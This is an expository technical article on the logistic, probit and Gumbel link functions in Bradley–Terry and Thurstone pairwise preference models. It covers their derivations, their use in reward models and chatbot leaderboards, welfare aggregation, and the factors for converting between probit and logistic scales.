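# Logistic, probit and Gumbel link functions in pairwise preference models

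## How pairwise choices become scores

A pairwise preference model is a statistical model of choices between two options at a time, such as two soft drinks, two chess players or two chatbot answers. It assigns each option a numerical score and uses the difference between two scores to predict the probability that one option will beat the other. The link function converts that difference into a probability. The two most common link functions are the logistic curve, which gives the Bradley–Terry model, and the cumulative normal curve, which gives the Thurstone–Mosteller model.

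The psychologist L. L. Thurstone published the normal version in 1927, in work on how people compare stimuli. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the logistic version in 1929 as a way to rate chess players. Little came of either model for more than twenty years. Frederick Mosteller supplied statistical methods for Thurstone's model in 1951, and in 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered Zermelo's, now called the Bradley-Terry model. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) trace this history in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* and remark that the two models usually give very similar fits in practice.

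### From a table to scores

Suppose 100 people compare three answers to the same question, two at a time:

| Comparison | Choose the first | Choose the second |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 62 | 38 |
| B or C | 77 | 23 |
| A or C | 85 | 15 |

The model gives each answer a score $s$ and sets

$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = F(s_i - s_j).$$

Here $F$ is the link, an increasing function with values between 0 and 1. The usual links are also symmetric, meaning $F(-d) = 1 - F(d)$, so options with equal scores each have probability 1/2 of being chosen, and the order of the options does not matter.

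With the logistic link, $F(d) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$, the score difference for a share $p$ is the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. This is $\ln(62/38) = 0.49$ for the first row and $\ln(77/23) = 1.21$ for the second. If C has score 0, then B has 1.21 and A has 1.70. These scores predict that 84.5% of people choose A over C, close to the 85% in the third row, which was not used to calculate them. The normal curve also fits the third row closely, with scores of 0.74 for B and 1.04 for A and a prediction of 85.2%.

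Real choices seldom fit a set of scores exactly, so analysts normally use the scores that make the whole table of choices most probable (maximum likelihood). *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) analyses a survey of 303 Vienna students who compared six foreign universities as places to spend a semester. Between London and Paris, 186 chose London, 91 chose Paris and 26 had no preference; splitting the undecided evenly gives London 66%. The fitted normal-link scores are 0.982 for London and 0.561 for Paris, and applying the cumulative normal distribution to their difference, 0.421, also gives 66%. The fit is looser for London against Stockholm, with 84% predicted and 86% observed. Some mismatch is expected because the model has only five free scores to fit fifteen comparisons.

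The word "link" is used in two opposite ways. In machine learning it usually means $F$ itself, the function from score difference to probability, and the inverse link maps a choice probability back to a score difference. *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (2026), for example, defines the link as a map from the real numbers to the interval from 0 to 1. Statisticians often swap the names. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth write $F(p_{ij}) = \lambda_i - \lambda_j$, where the function takes a probability and returns a difference in strength. Under the same convention, Yamasaki (2026) calls the logistic curve an "inverse link function" in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*. Strictly, "logit" and "probit" name functions of the probability, though many writers also use them for the logistic and normal models as a whole.

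### What the scores leave open

Adding 10 to all three scores in the example changes no prediction, because the model uses only the differences between scores. The data therefore cannot determine where zero should be. In *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) give two customary remedies, which are to make the scores sum to zero or to set the score of one option, called the reference option, to zero. The reference option in Cattelan's survey is Stockholm, so London's score of 0.982 means that it is 0.982 above Stockholm, not that anyone likes London. Cattelan points out that two people can make identical choices even if one likes every option and the other dislikes them all.

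The same problem arises between two separate studies. Each has its own arbitrary zero, so their scores are comparable only if at least one option appears in both. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people vote on ten language models trained by AI agents, and then on the models' ten successors in a second round. They report ratings as 1000 plus 400 times the score's distance from the average of the models in that round, so 1000 is the average of a different set of models each time. To make the rounds comparable, they entered an eleventh model, NVIDIA Instruct, in both and measured the others against it. The model that gained most went from 207 points below NVIDIA Instruct to 35 below. Its expected share of votes in comparisons with NVIDIA Instruct therefore rose from 23% to 45%, for answers with the same length and formatting.

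The unit of the scores is also arbitrary. Suppose the true rule is $P = F((s_i - s_j)/c)$, where the positive number $c$ measures how much random variation there is in people's choices. Doubling all the scores and $c$ changes no prediction, so analysts fix the unit by assuming a value for $c$. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, writes out the annotator-noise scale that the usual formulation implicitly sets to 1, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) lists a logistic scale of 1 among the assumptions that lead to the Bradley–Terry model.

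Even two studies that both assume normal noise can produce different scores from the same preferences. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) gives each option its own noise with standard deviation 1, so the difference between two options has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$. Under that convention, a 62% preference for A over B corresponds to a score difference of 0.43, compared with 0.31 in the example above, where the noise on the difference itself has standard deviation 1.

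Shifting or rescaling the scores does not change the ratio between score gaps. In the three-answer table, the gap from C to B is 2.47 times the gap from B to A with the logistic link, and 2.42 times with the normal one.

### Where such scores are in use

Much of the current interest comes from reward models. A reward model is a program that scores an answer to a given prompt; developers fit it to human choices and then train a chatbot to produce answers that score well. The standard training loss is

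$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected})\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic link and $r$ the score. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) uses this loss for text answers, and *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) builds on the same model for generated images. An untrained model that scores both answers equally starts at a loss of $\ln 2$, about 0.69. Only the difference enters the formula, so the zero of a reward model is as arbitrary as that of any other pairwise score, a point that *OR Else* (2026) makes about its own. Few people defend the logistic curve as a fact about human judgement. The textbook treatment in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends the model for its simple loss and warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility.

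Chatbot rankings use the same mathematics, with language models as the options. On Arena, the best-known platform, a user submits a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models side by side and may vote for one, as *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) describes. The leaderboard fits one Bradley–Terry score per model to these votes. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on 1.8 million votes and found that it fits poorly for closely related models. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, but the two models' results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. No pair of scores for the two models can match both figures. The paper's explanation is that near-copies share much of their noise, so the noise in a comparison is smaller for some pairs than for others. If so, replacing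 the logistic curve with the normal one would not fix the mismatch.

A third group of studies applies the method to language models themselves. Researchers repeatedly ask a model which of two outcomes it prefers, then fit scores with normal noise, usually called "Thurstonian utilities". Most of these studies follow a procedure that Mantas Mazeika and colleagues published in 2025. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) gave GPT-5.1 each of the 10,296 pairs of 144 classroom scenarios ten times. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fits a separate utility ranking for each of 28 combinations of language model and subject area, then tests whether models work harder when a prize would fund an outcome they rank highly.

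The logistic link is standard in one part of the field and the probit link in another, mostly because researchers kept the link used in earlier work. For many purposes, this causes no problems.

### Combining the scores of several people

Often the aim is to choose something for a group. A reward model trained on everyone's choices together does this implicitly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that pooled labels imply some rule for weighing people against each other, whether or not anyone chose it. The alternative is to estimate scores for each person or group and combine them with an explicit rule. Let $s_k(x)$ be person $k$'s score for outcome $x$. Three rules are common, and each picks the outcome with the highest total $W$.

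The plain sum adds the scores:

$$W_{\text{sum}}(x) = \sum_k s_k(x).$$

The classic defence of summing individual utilities is a 1955 theorem by John Harsanyi, which *The Sign Estimator* (2025) applies to reward models. If individuals and society both satisfy the standard axioms for choice under risk, and society treats everyone alike and is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, then social welfare has to be a sum of individual utilities. These utilities describe choices between gambles, so applying the theorem to reward models also requires assuming that a score fitted to noisy pairwise choices is such a utility.

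A concave transform gives less weight to gains at higher scores. One applies an increasing function $g$ that flattens out, such as a square root or a logarithm, to each person's score before summing:

$$W_g(x) = \sum_k g\big(s_k(x)\big).$$

The max-min rule looks only at whoever does worst:

$$W_{\min}(x) = \min_k s_k(x).$$

*α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) connects the rules with a single parameter $\alpha$ that sets how sharply $g$ flattens. At one extreme the rule becomes the plain sum, and at the other it becomes the max-min rule. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers the same range by changing people's weights instead.

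A small case shows how they come apart. Two people have scores for outcomes X and Y, each measured from a reference option at zero:

| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2 | Sum | Sum of square roots | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.44 | 0.5 |
| Y | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 2.53 | 1.6 |

The sum favours X and the other two rules favour Y. Moving from Y to X, person 1 gains 1.4 and person 2 loses 1.1. Under the square root rule, person 1's gain is only 0.47, because it comes high on the scale, while person 2's loss is 0.56.

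That calculation makes sense only if the size of a score difference means something. When the task is to rank options for one person, much less will do. Any increasing change to the scores, however violent, leaves the order alone, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues on this ground that a reward model meant for picking the best answer only has to get the order right. (There is a catch in practice. Developers usually penalize a chatbot for drifting from its starting point, and the size of the scores then decides how far it moves.)

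Each person's ranking of the options is not enough to determine a group's choice. If person 1's score for X falls from 3.0 to 2.5, person 1 still prefers X and person 2 still prefers Y, but the sums become 3.0 for X and 3.2 for Y, so Y now wins under the plain sum as well. The concave transform also depends on where zero is set. Adding 4 to every entry in the original table fits the pairwise choices equally well, and the sum still favours X by 0.3, but the square roots now total 4.77 for X and 4.73 for Y, so that rule switches from Y to X. Some rules depend heavily on where zero is. *GTAlign* (2025) combines the welfare of a user and of a language model as the square root of their product, which is zero whenever either is zero. With pairwise scores, zero is wherever the analyst put the reference option, so anyone who uses such a rule has to justify that choice.

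Scores from different people may not share the same unit. Someone who picks X over Y nine times in ten gets a logistic score difference of 2.20, and someone who picks X six times in ten gets 0.41, so the first person counts more than five times as much when the scores are added. The first person may care more, or may just answer more consistently. The choices alone can't distinguish these explanations, so adding the scores means assuming that a larger difference reflects a stronger preference.

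Changing the link from the logistic curve to the normal one preserves the order of each person's options when they are compared with a reference, but changes the spacing between them, as the cut from 3.0 to 2.5 did. In the table of three answers, the spacing hardly changed, and both curves predicted the remaining comparison to within a percentage point. This leaves open whether two links that fit the same choices almost equally well can still rank outcomes for a group differently.

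## Where the logistic, probit and Gumbel curves come from

The logistic and probit links both come from the random utility model. Each option's utility at the moment of choice is its score plus random noise, $U_i = s_i + \varepsilon_i$, and the person picks the option with the higher utility. Thurstone took the noise to be variation in a single person's sensations. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2024) describes a mathematically equivalent interpretation, in which everyone shares the score and the noise is each person's private taste.

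Option $i$ beats option $j$ when $s_i + \varepsilon_i > s_j + \varepsilon_j$, which is the same as $\varepsilon_j - \varepsilon_i < s_i - s_j$. So

$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = P(\varepsilon_j - \varepsilon_i < s_i - s_j) = F(s_i - s_j),$$

where $F$ is the distribution function of the difference between two noise terms. That difference can have a very different distribution from either term alone, and most of the confusion about "Gumbel links" comes from mixing up the two.

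### Normal noise gives the probit link

Suppose the noise on each option is independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. The variances of independent terms add, so the difference is normal with variance $2\sigma^2$ and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. This gives

$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s_i - s_j}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

Setting $\sigma = 1/\sqrt{2}$ gives the plain probit link $\Phi(d)$. The $\sqrt{2}$ only changes the unit of the scores, which is why the same 62% preference gave two different score differences earlier.

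Thurstone's simplest version, Case V, also lets the noise terms have a common correlation $r$. The variance of the difference is then $2\sigma^2(1-r)$, so the correlation also only changes the unit. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, explains this by splitting correlated noise into an independent part for each option and a part that all options share. The shared part raises or lowers every utility equally, so it never affects a choice and could have any distribution. Choices can therefore reveal the shape of the noise only if we assume the terms are independent.

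### Gumbel noise gives the logistic link

The Gumbel distribution describes the largest of many random quantities, such as the highest level a river reaches in a year. Its standard form has the distribution function

$$P(\varepsilon \le x) = \exp(-e^{-x}).$$

The Gumbel distribution is skewed, with a longer tail on the right. Older work in psychology, including Yellott's, calls it the double exponential distribution. Gumbel noise is now a routine assumption in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training chatbots on human choices. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), for instance, gives each annotator a true utility for each response, adds independent Gumbel noise and obtains the Bradley–Terry model.

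Yellott's derivation, which he credits to Holman and Marley, turns the choice into a race. Start with an exponential variable $Y$, the waiting time for an event that happens at a constant rate of once per unit of time, so that $P(Y > y) = e^{-y}$. Then $-\ln Y$ has a Gumbel distribution, because

$$P(-\ln Y \le x) = P(Y \ge e^{-x}) = \exp(-e^{-x}).$$

Now write each noise term as $\varepsilon_i = -\ln Y_i$ and each score as $s_i = \ln v_i$, where $v_i$ is a positive number. The utility of option $i$ becomes

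$$U_i = \ln v_i - \ln Y_i = \ln(v_i / Y_i),$$

so the option with the highest utility is the one with the smallest value of $Y_i/v_i$. Dividing by $v_i$ speeds up the clock: $P(Y_i/v_i > t) = e^{-v_i t}$, which is the waiting time for an event with rate $v_i$. Option $i$ wins if its event comes first. The probability density of its event happening at time $t$ is $v_i e^{-v_i t}$, and the probability that the rival's event has not happened by then is $e^{-v_j t}$. Multiplying these and adding up over all times gives

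$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \int_0^\infty v_i e^{-v_i t}\, e^{-v_j t}\, dt = \frac{v_i}{v_i + v_j} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}},$$

which is the logistic link. If the noise has scale $\tau$ instead of 1, $s_i - s_j$ becomes $(s_i - s_j)/\tau$.

In the earlier example of three answers, the logistic scores of 1.70, 1.21 and 0 correspond to rates of 5.46 for A, 3.35 for B and 1 for C. A beats B with probability 5.46/(5.46 + 3.35), or 62%, as in the table. The race also works with more than two answers. If people see all three at once and pick one, each answer's chance of being picked is its rate divided by the total, which is 56% for A, 34% for B and 10% for C.

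### Two meanings of "Gumbel link"

For pairwise choices, a model with independent Gumbel noise is the Bradley–Terry model, so "Gumbel" in this sense and "logistic" name the same model. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (2025) lists them as a single model, whose logistic curve "stems from Gumbel CDFs" (cumulative distribution functions).

The other possible meaning is a link that uses the Gumbel distribution function itself as $F$:

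$$F(d) = \exp(-e^{-d}).$$

This is the Gumbel-curve link. Its mirror image, $1 - \exp(-e^{d})$, is usually called complementary log-log and is common in regressions with a yes-or-no outcome. Both are different models from Bradley–Terry. Zhang and Ying mention both senses of "Gumbel" within a few lines, noting that Gumbel noise gives the logistic link and listing the complementary log-log model separately among the alternatives. Because the names vary, it is safer to go by the formula. Kordas (2023), in the lecture notes *Binary Choice Models*, calls the mirror image "log-log" and the Gumbel curve "c-log-log", the reverse of the usual practice.

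Independent noise terms with the same distribution can never produce either of these curves. If $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are two such terms, swapping their labels changes nothing, so $\varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_1$ has the same distribution as $\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2$. For continuous noise it follows that

$$F(-d) = P(\varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_1 \le -d) = P(\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2 \ge d) = P(\varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_1 \ge d) = 1 - F(d).$$

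However skewed the noise on each option is, the skew cancels in the subtraction.

The Gumbel curve also has a more basic problem, regardless of the noise. The two choice probabilities must add up to 1, so a link that applies whichever option comes first has to be symmetric. The Gumbel curve is not symmetric. Its value at $d = 0$ is 0.37, so each of two equally good options would win only 37% of the time.

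Shifting the curve so that $F(0) = 0.5$ does not rescue it. The shifted curve is

$$F(d) = \exp(-e^{-(d + 0.367)}) = 2^{-e^{-d}}.$$

It reaches 0.90 at a score difference of 1.88. At $-1.88$ its value is 0.01, where a coherent model needs 0.10.

| Link | Difference that gives 90% | A over B | B over A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 2.20 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Probit | 1.28 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
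| Gumbel curve, recentred | 1.88 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| Its mirror image, recentred | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 1.09 |

Scores fitted with the recentred Gumbel curve depend on which option the data file lists first. Suppose 90% of people choose A over B. If the file lists A first, the analyst solves $F(s_A - s_B) = 0.90$ and finds that A leads by 1.88. If it lists B first, the equation becomes $F(s_B - s_A) = 0.10$, and A leads by only 1.20.

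Methods for paired comparisons therefore tend to exclude such curves from the start. *When Less Is More* (2025) makes symmetry about zero part of its definition of a link. The R package BradleyTerry2 lets users replace the logistic link only with the probit or Cauchy link, both of which are symmetric, according to its guide, *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025).

### Where an asymmetric link can make sense

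The symmetry argument assumes that the two options are interchangeable. Sometimes they aren't. Suppose people always compare a new proposal with the same status quo, and that they know the status quo so well that its utility is a fixed number $c$. Only the proposal has noise, and a person accepts it when $s + \varepsilon > c$. With Gumbel noise the probability of acceptance is

$$P(\varepsilon > c - s) = 1 - \exp(-e^{s - c}),$$

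which is the complementary log-log curve. If the proposal's utility is steady and the Gumbel noise is in the standard that people hold it to, the probability becomes $P(s > c + \varepsilon) = \exp(-e^{-(s-c)})$, the Gumbel curve itself. Nothing incoherent happens in either case, because the probability of keeping the status quo is just 1 minus the probability of accepting the proposal.

These curves apply only to comparisons with the status quo. In the first case, each proposal has its own Gumbel noise, so the link for a choice between two proposals is logistic again. In the second case, the proposals have no noise, so everyone would pick the one with the higher score. An analyst who fits an asymmetric curve to accept-or-reject data therefore can't use it for comparisons among the proposals.

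Two named options can also differ in how variable they are. In Kordas's example, a student either walks to class or takes the bus, and each option has its own random term. If the two terms have different distributions (the bus is usually on time but occasionally very late), their difference can be skewed. The formula must then specify the order of subtraction, because "bus minus walk" and "walk minus bus" need different curves.

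Position is another possible source of asymmetry. People may favour the answer on the left, and sports teams do better at home. The usual remedy is to keep the symmetric link and add a term to the score difference, which is positive when option $i$ has the favoured position and negative when $j$ does. In the BradleyTerry2 guide's baseball example, the estimated home advantage is 0.302 on the logistic scale, which multiplies the home team's odds of winning by 1.35. Milwaukee's score is 0.144 above Detroit's, so its chance of beating Detroit is 61% at home and 46% away. *Paired comparison model*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, describes a version by Beaver and Gokhale with a separate order effect for each pair.

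One could instead apply an asymmetric link to the score of the first-listed option minus that of the second. This would be coherent, since "A or B?" and "B or A?" are then different questions. But the recentred Gumbel curve would imply an odd position effect. An option that wins 90% of the time when listed first would win 99% of the time when listed second, while two equally good options would show no position effect. Choosing this model over one with a single added term for position would require good evidence.

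### How much pairwise choices reveal about the noise

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed the choice axiom, which leads to the logistic model without referring to noise. The axiom implies that the odds between two options are the same whatever other options are available. Each option then has a positive number $v_i$, and its chance of being chosen from any set is $v_i$ divided by the total for the set, as in the race above. For pairs, this means odds multiply. If A beats B by 4 to 1 and B beats C by 4 to 1, then A beats C by 16 to 1, or 94% of the time, compared with 95% under the probit link.

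Adams and Messick had already shown in 1957 that, among models with independent and identically distributed noise, only those whose noise differences are logistic reproduce this pattern for pairs. Yellott's proof starts from the composition rule, the formula by which a link predicts the third comparison from the other two:

$$P(a \text{ over } c) = F\big(F^{-1}(P(a \text{ over } b)) + F^{-1}(P(b \text{ over } c))\big).$$

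Suppose two links $F$ and $G$ always give the same predictions. Let $h(x) = G^{-1}(F(x))$, which converts a score difference under $F$ into the one that gives the same probability under $G$. Then $h(x + y)$ must equal $h(x) + h(y)$ for all $x$ and $y$. The only continuous functions that satisfy this are $h(x) = ax$, so $G$ must be $F$ with the scores measured in a different unit. Any two links that differ by more than a change of unit therefore give different predictions for some set of pairwise choices, at least in principle.

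Different noise distributions can produce the same logistic link. Reversing the Gumbel distribution, so that its long tail is on the left, leaves the link unchanged because it only flips the sign of $\varepsilon_j - \varepsilon_i$, whose distribution is symmetric. Yellott adapts a 1964 result by R. G. Laha to show that some distributions unrelated to the Gumbel also have logistic differences. Laha's formula for one of them takes up at least a page, and Yellott remarks that nobody would be tempted to build a theory of choice on it.

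The characteristic function $c(t) = E[e^{it\varepsilon}]$ describes the distribution of the noise $\varepsilon$ as a combination of waves, each with an amplitude and a phase. The difference between two independent draws of $\varepsilon$ has the characteristic function $c(t)\,c(-t) = |c(t)|^2$, which depends only on the amplitudes. Two noise distributions with the same amplitudes therefore give the same link, even if their phases differ.

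Choices among three options, unlike pairwise choices, depend on the phase of the noise's characteristic function $c$. They are determined by the joint distribution of $\varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_3 - \varepsilon_1$, whose characteristic function is $c(t_1)\,c(t_2)\,c(-t_1 - t_2)$. Yellott proves that if $c$ is never zero, this expression determines the noise distribution, apart from its unit and average level. The Gumbel characteristic function is never zero, so Gumbel noise is the only independent and identically distributed noise that satisfies Luce's axiom when people choose from three options as well as from pairs.

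The three answers from earlier show the difference. Ordinary and reversed Gumbel noise give identical predictions for every pair, and different ones when people pick the best of all three:

| Noise | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 56% | 34% | 10% |
| Reversed Gumbel | 59% | 35% | 6% |

The skew of Gumbel noise also affects rankings. Under Luce's axiom, ranking options from best to worst gives different probabilities from ranking them from worst to best. For the three answers, the order A, B, C has a probability of 42.9% if people pick the best first and 41.8% if they pick the worst first. Yellott (1980), in *Generalized thurstone models for ranking*, attributes this difference to the skew, since picking the worst option amounts to picking the best with all the noise reversed. In a computer search over three-option cases, the difference never exceeded 5 percentage points, which he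 thought too small to detect in practice.

Normal noise is the exception for pairs, because no other independent noise produces an exact probit link. Harald Cramér proved in 1936 that if the sum or difference of two independent variables is normal, both variables must be normal. Thurstone had already assumed this in 1927.

For a reward model trained only on pairs, the Gumbel assumption is therefore a matter of convenience. The data could support the logistic link, but they could not show that the noise behind it is Gumbel.

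### Reasons for preferring one noise

Thurstone chose the normal distribution because it was the standard one in statistics and fitted his data well. He left the choice of distribution open and suggested trying other shapes, including a triangular one.

Thompson and Singh offered a rationale for both models in 1967. Suppose a sensation is built up from a large number of independent signals. If the sensation is their sum, the central limit theorem makes it approximately normal, and the result is Thurstone's model. If it is the strongest single signal, the result is Bradley–Terry, because the maximum of many signals tends to follow a Gumbel distribution. For exponential signals this takes one line. The chance that the largest of $n$ signals is below $x + \ln n$ is

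$$\left(1 - \frac{e^{-x}}{n}\right)^n \to \exp(-e^{-x}) \quad \text{as } n \to \infty.$$

The second half of the argument requires large signals to become rare quickly enough, as they do for normal and exponential signals, because the Gumbel is only one of three possible limits for a maximum. The argument also depends on a claim about how the brain combines signals, which pairwise choices alone can hardly test.

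Yellott's own argument for Gumbel noise concerns choice itself. Offer someone a cup of coffee, a cup of tea or a glass of milk. Then offer $k$ identical cups of coffee, $k$ of tea and $k$ glasses of milk, still allowing only one drink. It seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee should stay the same. Yellott proves that if every cup has its own independent noise, this holds for all scores and all $k$ only when the noise is Gumbel. The best of $k$ Gumbel terms has the distribution function

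$$\big[\exp(-e^{-x})\big]^k = \exp(-k e^{-x}) = \exp(-e^{-(x - \ln k)}),$$

which is the same curve moved up by $\ln k$. Every drink gains the same amount, so nothing changes. With normal noise, the best of many cups varies less than a single cup does, and the better drink gains an advantage. If someone prefers coffee to tea 76% of the time with one cup of each, the figure rises to about 89% with ten.

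The argument's weak point is its assumption that the noise is independent for each cup. Someone who happens to feel like coffee today will feel that way about all ten cups. If identical cups share all their noise, adding more of them changes nothing under any distribution, and the argument no longer favours the Gumbel. Bakshi and colleagues' results for closely related language models support this objection, since near-copies seemed to share much of their noise.

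The two models are also the endpoints of a single family. *A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models* (Stern, 1990) describes a contest in which two players score points at random, each at a constant rate, and the first to reach $r$ points wins. The time a player needs has a gamma distribution with shape $r$. When $r = 1$, the contest is the exponential race described above and gives the Bradley–Terry model. As $r$ grows, each player's time becomes a sum of many waits, and the model approaches Thurstone–Mosteller.

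Longer contests also favour the stronger player. Someone with a 60% chance of winning each point wins 60% of contests to one point, 73% of those to five and 83% of those to eleven. The score difference corresponds to the log of the ratio between the players' rates. A given difference gives the stronger player a better chance of winning as $r$ increases, so the curve approaches the probit only after rescaling. Under Stern's account, the choices of someone who decides on a single impression follow the logistic curve, while those of someone who weighs up many small points are closer to the probit, with intermediate cases falling between the two.

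### Other symmetric links

The linear link is $F(d) = (1 + d)/2$ for score differences $d$ between $-1$ and 1, and 0 or 1 beyond that range. Within the range, the score difference equals the difference between the two win probabilities (80% against 20% gives 0.6). The link is symmetric, but no independent and identically distributed noise produces it. The difference between two such noise terms has characteristic function $|c(t)|^2$, where $c(t)$ is the characteristic function of each term, so it is never negative. The linear link would need that difference to be uniform, and the characteristic function of a uniform variable is sometimes negative.

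The Cauchy link, $F(d) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{\pi}\arctan(d)$, comes from Cauchy noise, which produces frequent extreme values, so the lower-scoring option still wins fairly often even when the scores are very different.

Exponential noise gives the Laplace link. For $d \ge 0$, option $j$ wins only if its noise exceeds that of option $i$ by more than $d$, which has probability $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-d}$. So

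$$F(d) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-d} \quad (d \ge 0), \qquad F(d) = \tfrac{1}{2}e^{d} \quad (d < 0).$$

The biologist Richard Dawkins arrived at the same predictions in 1969 from a mechanism with no noisy utilities in it. In his threshold model, each option has a threshold, lower for better options, and the animal's level of excitation varies at random. If the excitation falls below both thresholds, the animal waits for another draw. If it falls between them, the animal takes the better option, and if it exceeds both, the animal picks at random. Let $q_i$ be the probability that the excitation exceeds option $i$'s threshold. Given that the animal makes a choice, it takes the better option $i$ over $j$ with probability

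$$\frac{(q_i - q_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}q_j}{q_i} = 1 - \frac{q_j}{2q_i},$$

which is the Laplace link with scores $s_i = \ln q_i$.

The match holds only for pairs. With three options, the threshold model's probability of choosing the worst one does not depend on how good the middle one is, which is impossible in any model with independent and identically distributed noise. Yellott reports that on pairs, Dawkins's model, Luce's axiom and Thurstone's Case V made nearly identical predictions and all fitted Dawkins's extensive data very well.

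## Scale factors and tails

Scores fitted with the logistic link are larger than probit scores fitted to the same choices, usually by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8. In the earlier example of three answers, A led C by 1.70 on the logistic scale and by 1.04 on the probit scale. Most of the difference comes from the units, and multiplying the probit scores by a constant removes it. The same constant no longer converts the scores accurately when one option is almost always preferred.

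### Why the raw numbers differ

The probit and logistic links fix the arbitrary unit of the scores differently. Under the plain probit link $\Phi(d)$, the noise in a comparison has standard deviation 1. Under the plain logistic link, the noise has variance $\pi^2/3$, as the textbook chapter *Discrete Choice and Limited Dependent Variables* notes, which is a standard deviation of 1.81. A score difference of 2.20 therefore means that 90% of people prefer the first option under the logistic link, and 98.6% under the probit link.

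The usual conversion multiplies the probit difference by a scale factor $c$:

$$\text{logistic difference} \approx c \times \text{probit difference}.$$

One probit is about 1.7 logits. *The Normal Cumulative Distribution Function and the Logistic Ogive* (Linacre, 1997) reverses the rule, giving it as "1 logit ≈ 1.7 probits".

The factors below assume that the noise on the difference between two options has standard deviation 1. The other convention for probit scores gives each option's own noise a standard deviation of 1, which divides every factor by $\sqrt{2}$, so 1.702 becomes 1.20.

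### Four ways to match the curves

Choosing $c$ means making $\sigma(cd)$ resemble $\Phi(d)$, and the answer depends on what "resemble" means.

One option is to match the slopes at zero, where the two options are equally good. The logistic curve has slope 1/4 there, so $\sigma(cd)$ has slope $c/4$. The normal curve has slope $1/\sqrt{2\pi} = 0.399$. Setting these equal gives

$$c = \frac{4}{\sqrt{2\pi}} = \sqrt{\frac{8}{\pi}} = 1.596.$$

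This factor keeps the logistic curve below the normal curve for every positive difference. Econometricians often use the rounded value 1.6, which Takeshi Amemiya found by trial and error in 1981.

The best-known factor, 1.702, minimizes the largest vertical gap between the curves. D. C. Haley derived it in 1952, and Camilli (1994), in *Origin of the Scaling Constant d = 1.7 in Item Response Theory*, retraces the derivation. As $c$ rises above 1.596, the logistic curve gets steeper and starts to overshoot the normal curve at moderate differences, while its shortfall at large differences shrinks. The largest gap is smallest when the overshoot and the shortfall are equal. Bowling, Khasawneh and colleagues (2009), in *A logistic approximation to the cumulative normal distribution*, put this gap at 0.0095, at a probit difference of 0.57, where the probit link predicts 71.6% and the rescaled logistic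 link 72.5%. The logistic link falls short by the same amount at a difference of about 2.04, where the probit link predicts 98.0% and the logistic link 97.0%.

Savalei (2006), in *Logistic Approximation to the Normal*, proposed 1.749, which minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This measures how badly one distribution stands in for another. For draws $Z$ from the normal distribution, it is the average log of the ratio between the true density and the substitute:

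$$\int \phi(z) \ln \frac{\phi(z)}{c\,\sigma'(cz)}\, dz,$$

where $\phi$ is the normal density and $\sigma'$ the logistic one. Setting the derivative with respect to $c$ to zero gives the condition

$$c \; E\big[Z \tanh(cZ/2)\big] = 1,$$

and solving it numerically gives 1.749. Someone who had an endless supply of normal random numbers and fitted a logistic distribution to them by maximum likelihood would arrive at the same value. The divergence is not symmetric, so the direction matters. Fitting a normal distribution to logistic numbers gives 1.814, because the best-fitting normal simply takes over the standard deviation of the data.

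Matching standard deviations directly gives the same $\pi/\sqrt{3} = 1.814$. This factor is the easiest of the four to derive but matches probabilities worst, because a few very large draws account for much of the logistic distribution's variance.

| What the factor matches | Factor | Largest gap, in percentage points | Probit prediction at that gap | Prediction at which the factor is exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
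| Slope at zero | 1.596 | 1.8 | 96% | 50% only |
| Smallest maximum gap | 1.702 | 0.95 | 72% and 98% | 89% |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 1.749 | 1.5 | 74% | 93% |
| Standard deviation | 1.814 | 2.3 | 75% | 96% |

(Every factor is also exact at 50%, where both differences are zero.)

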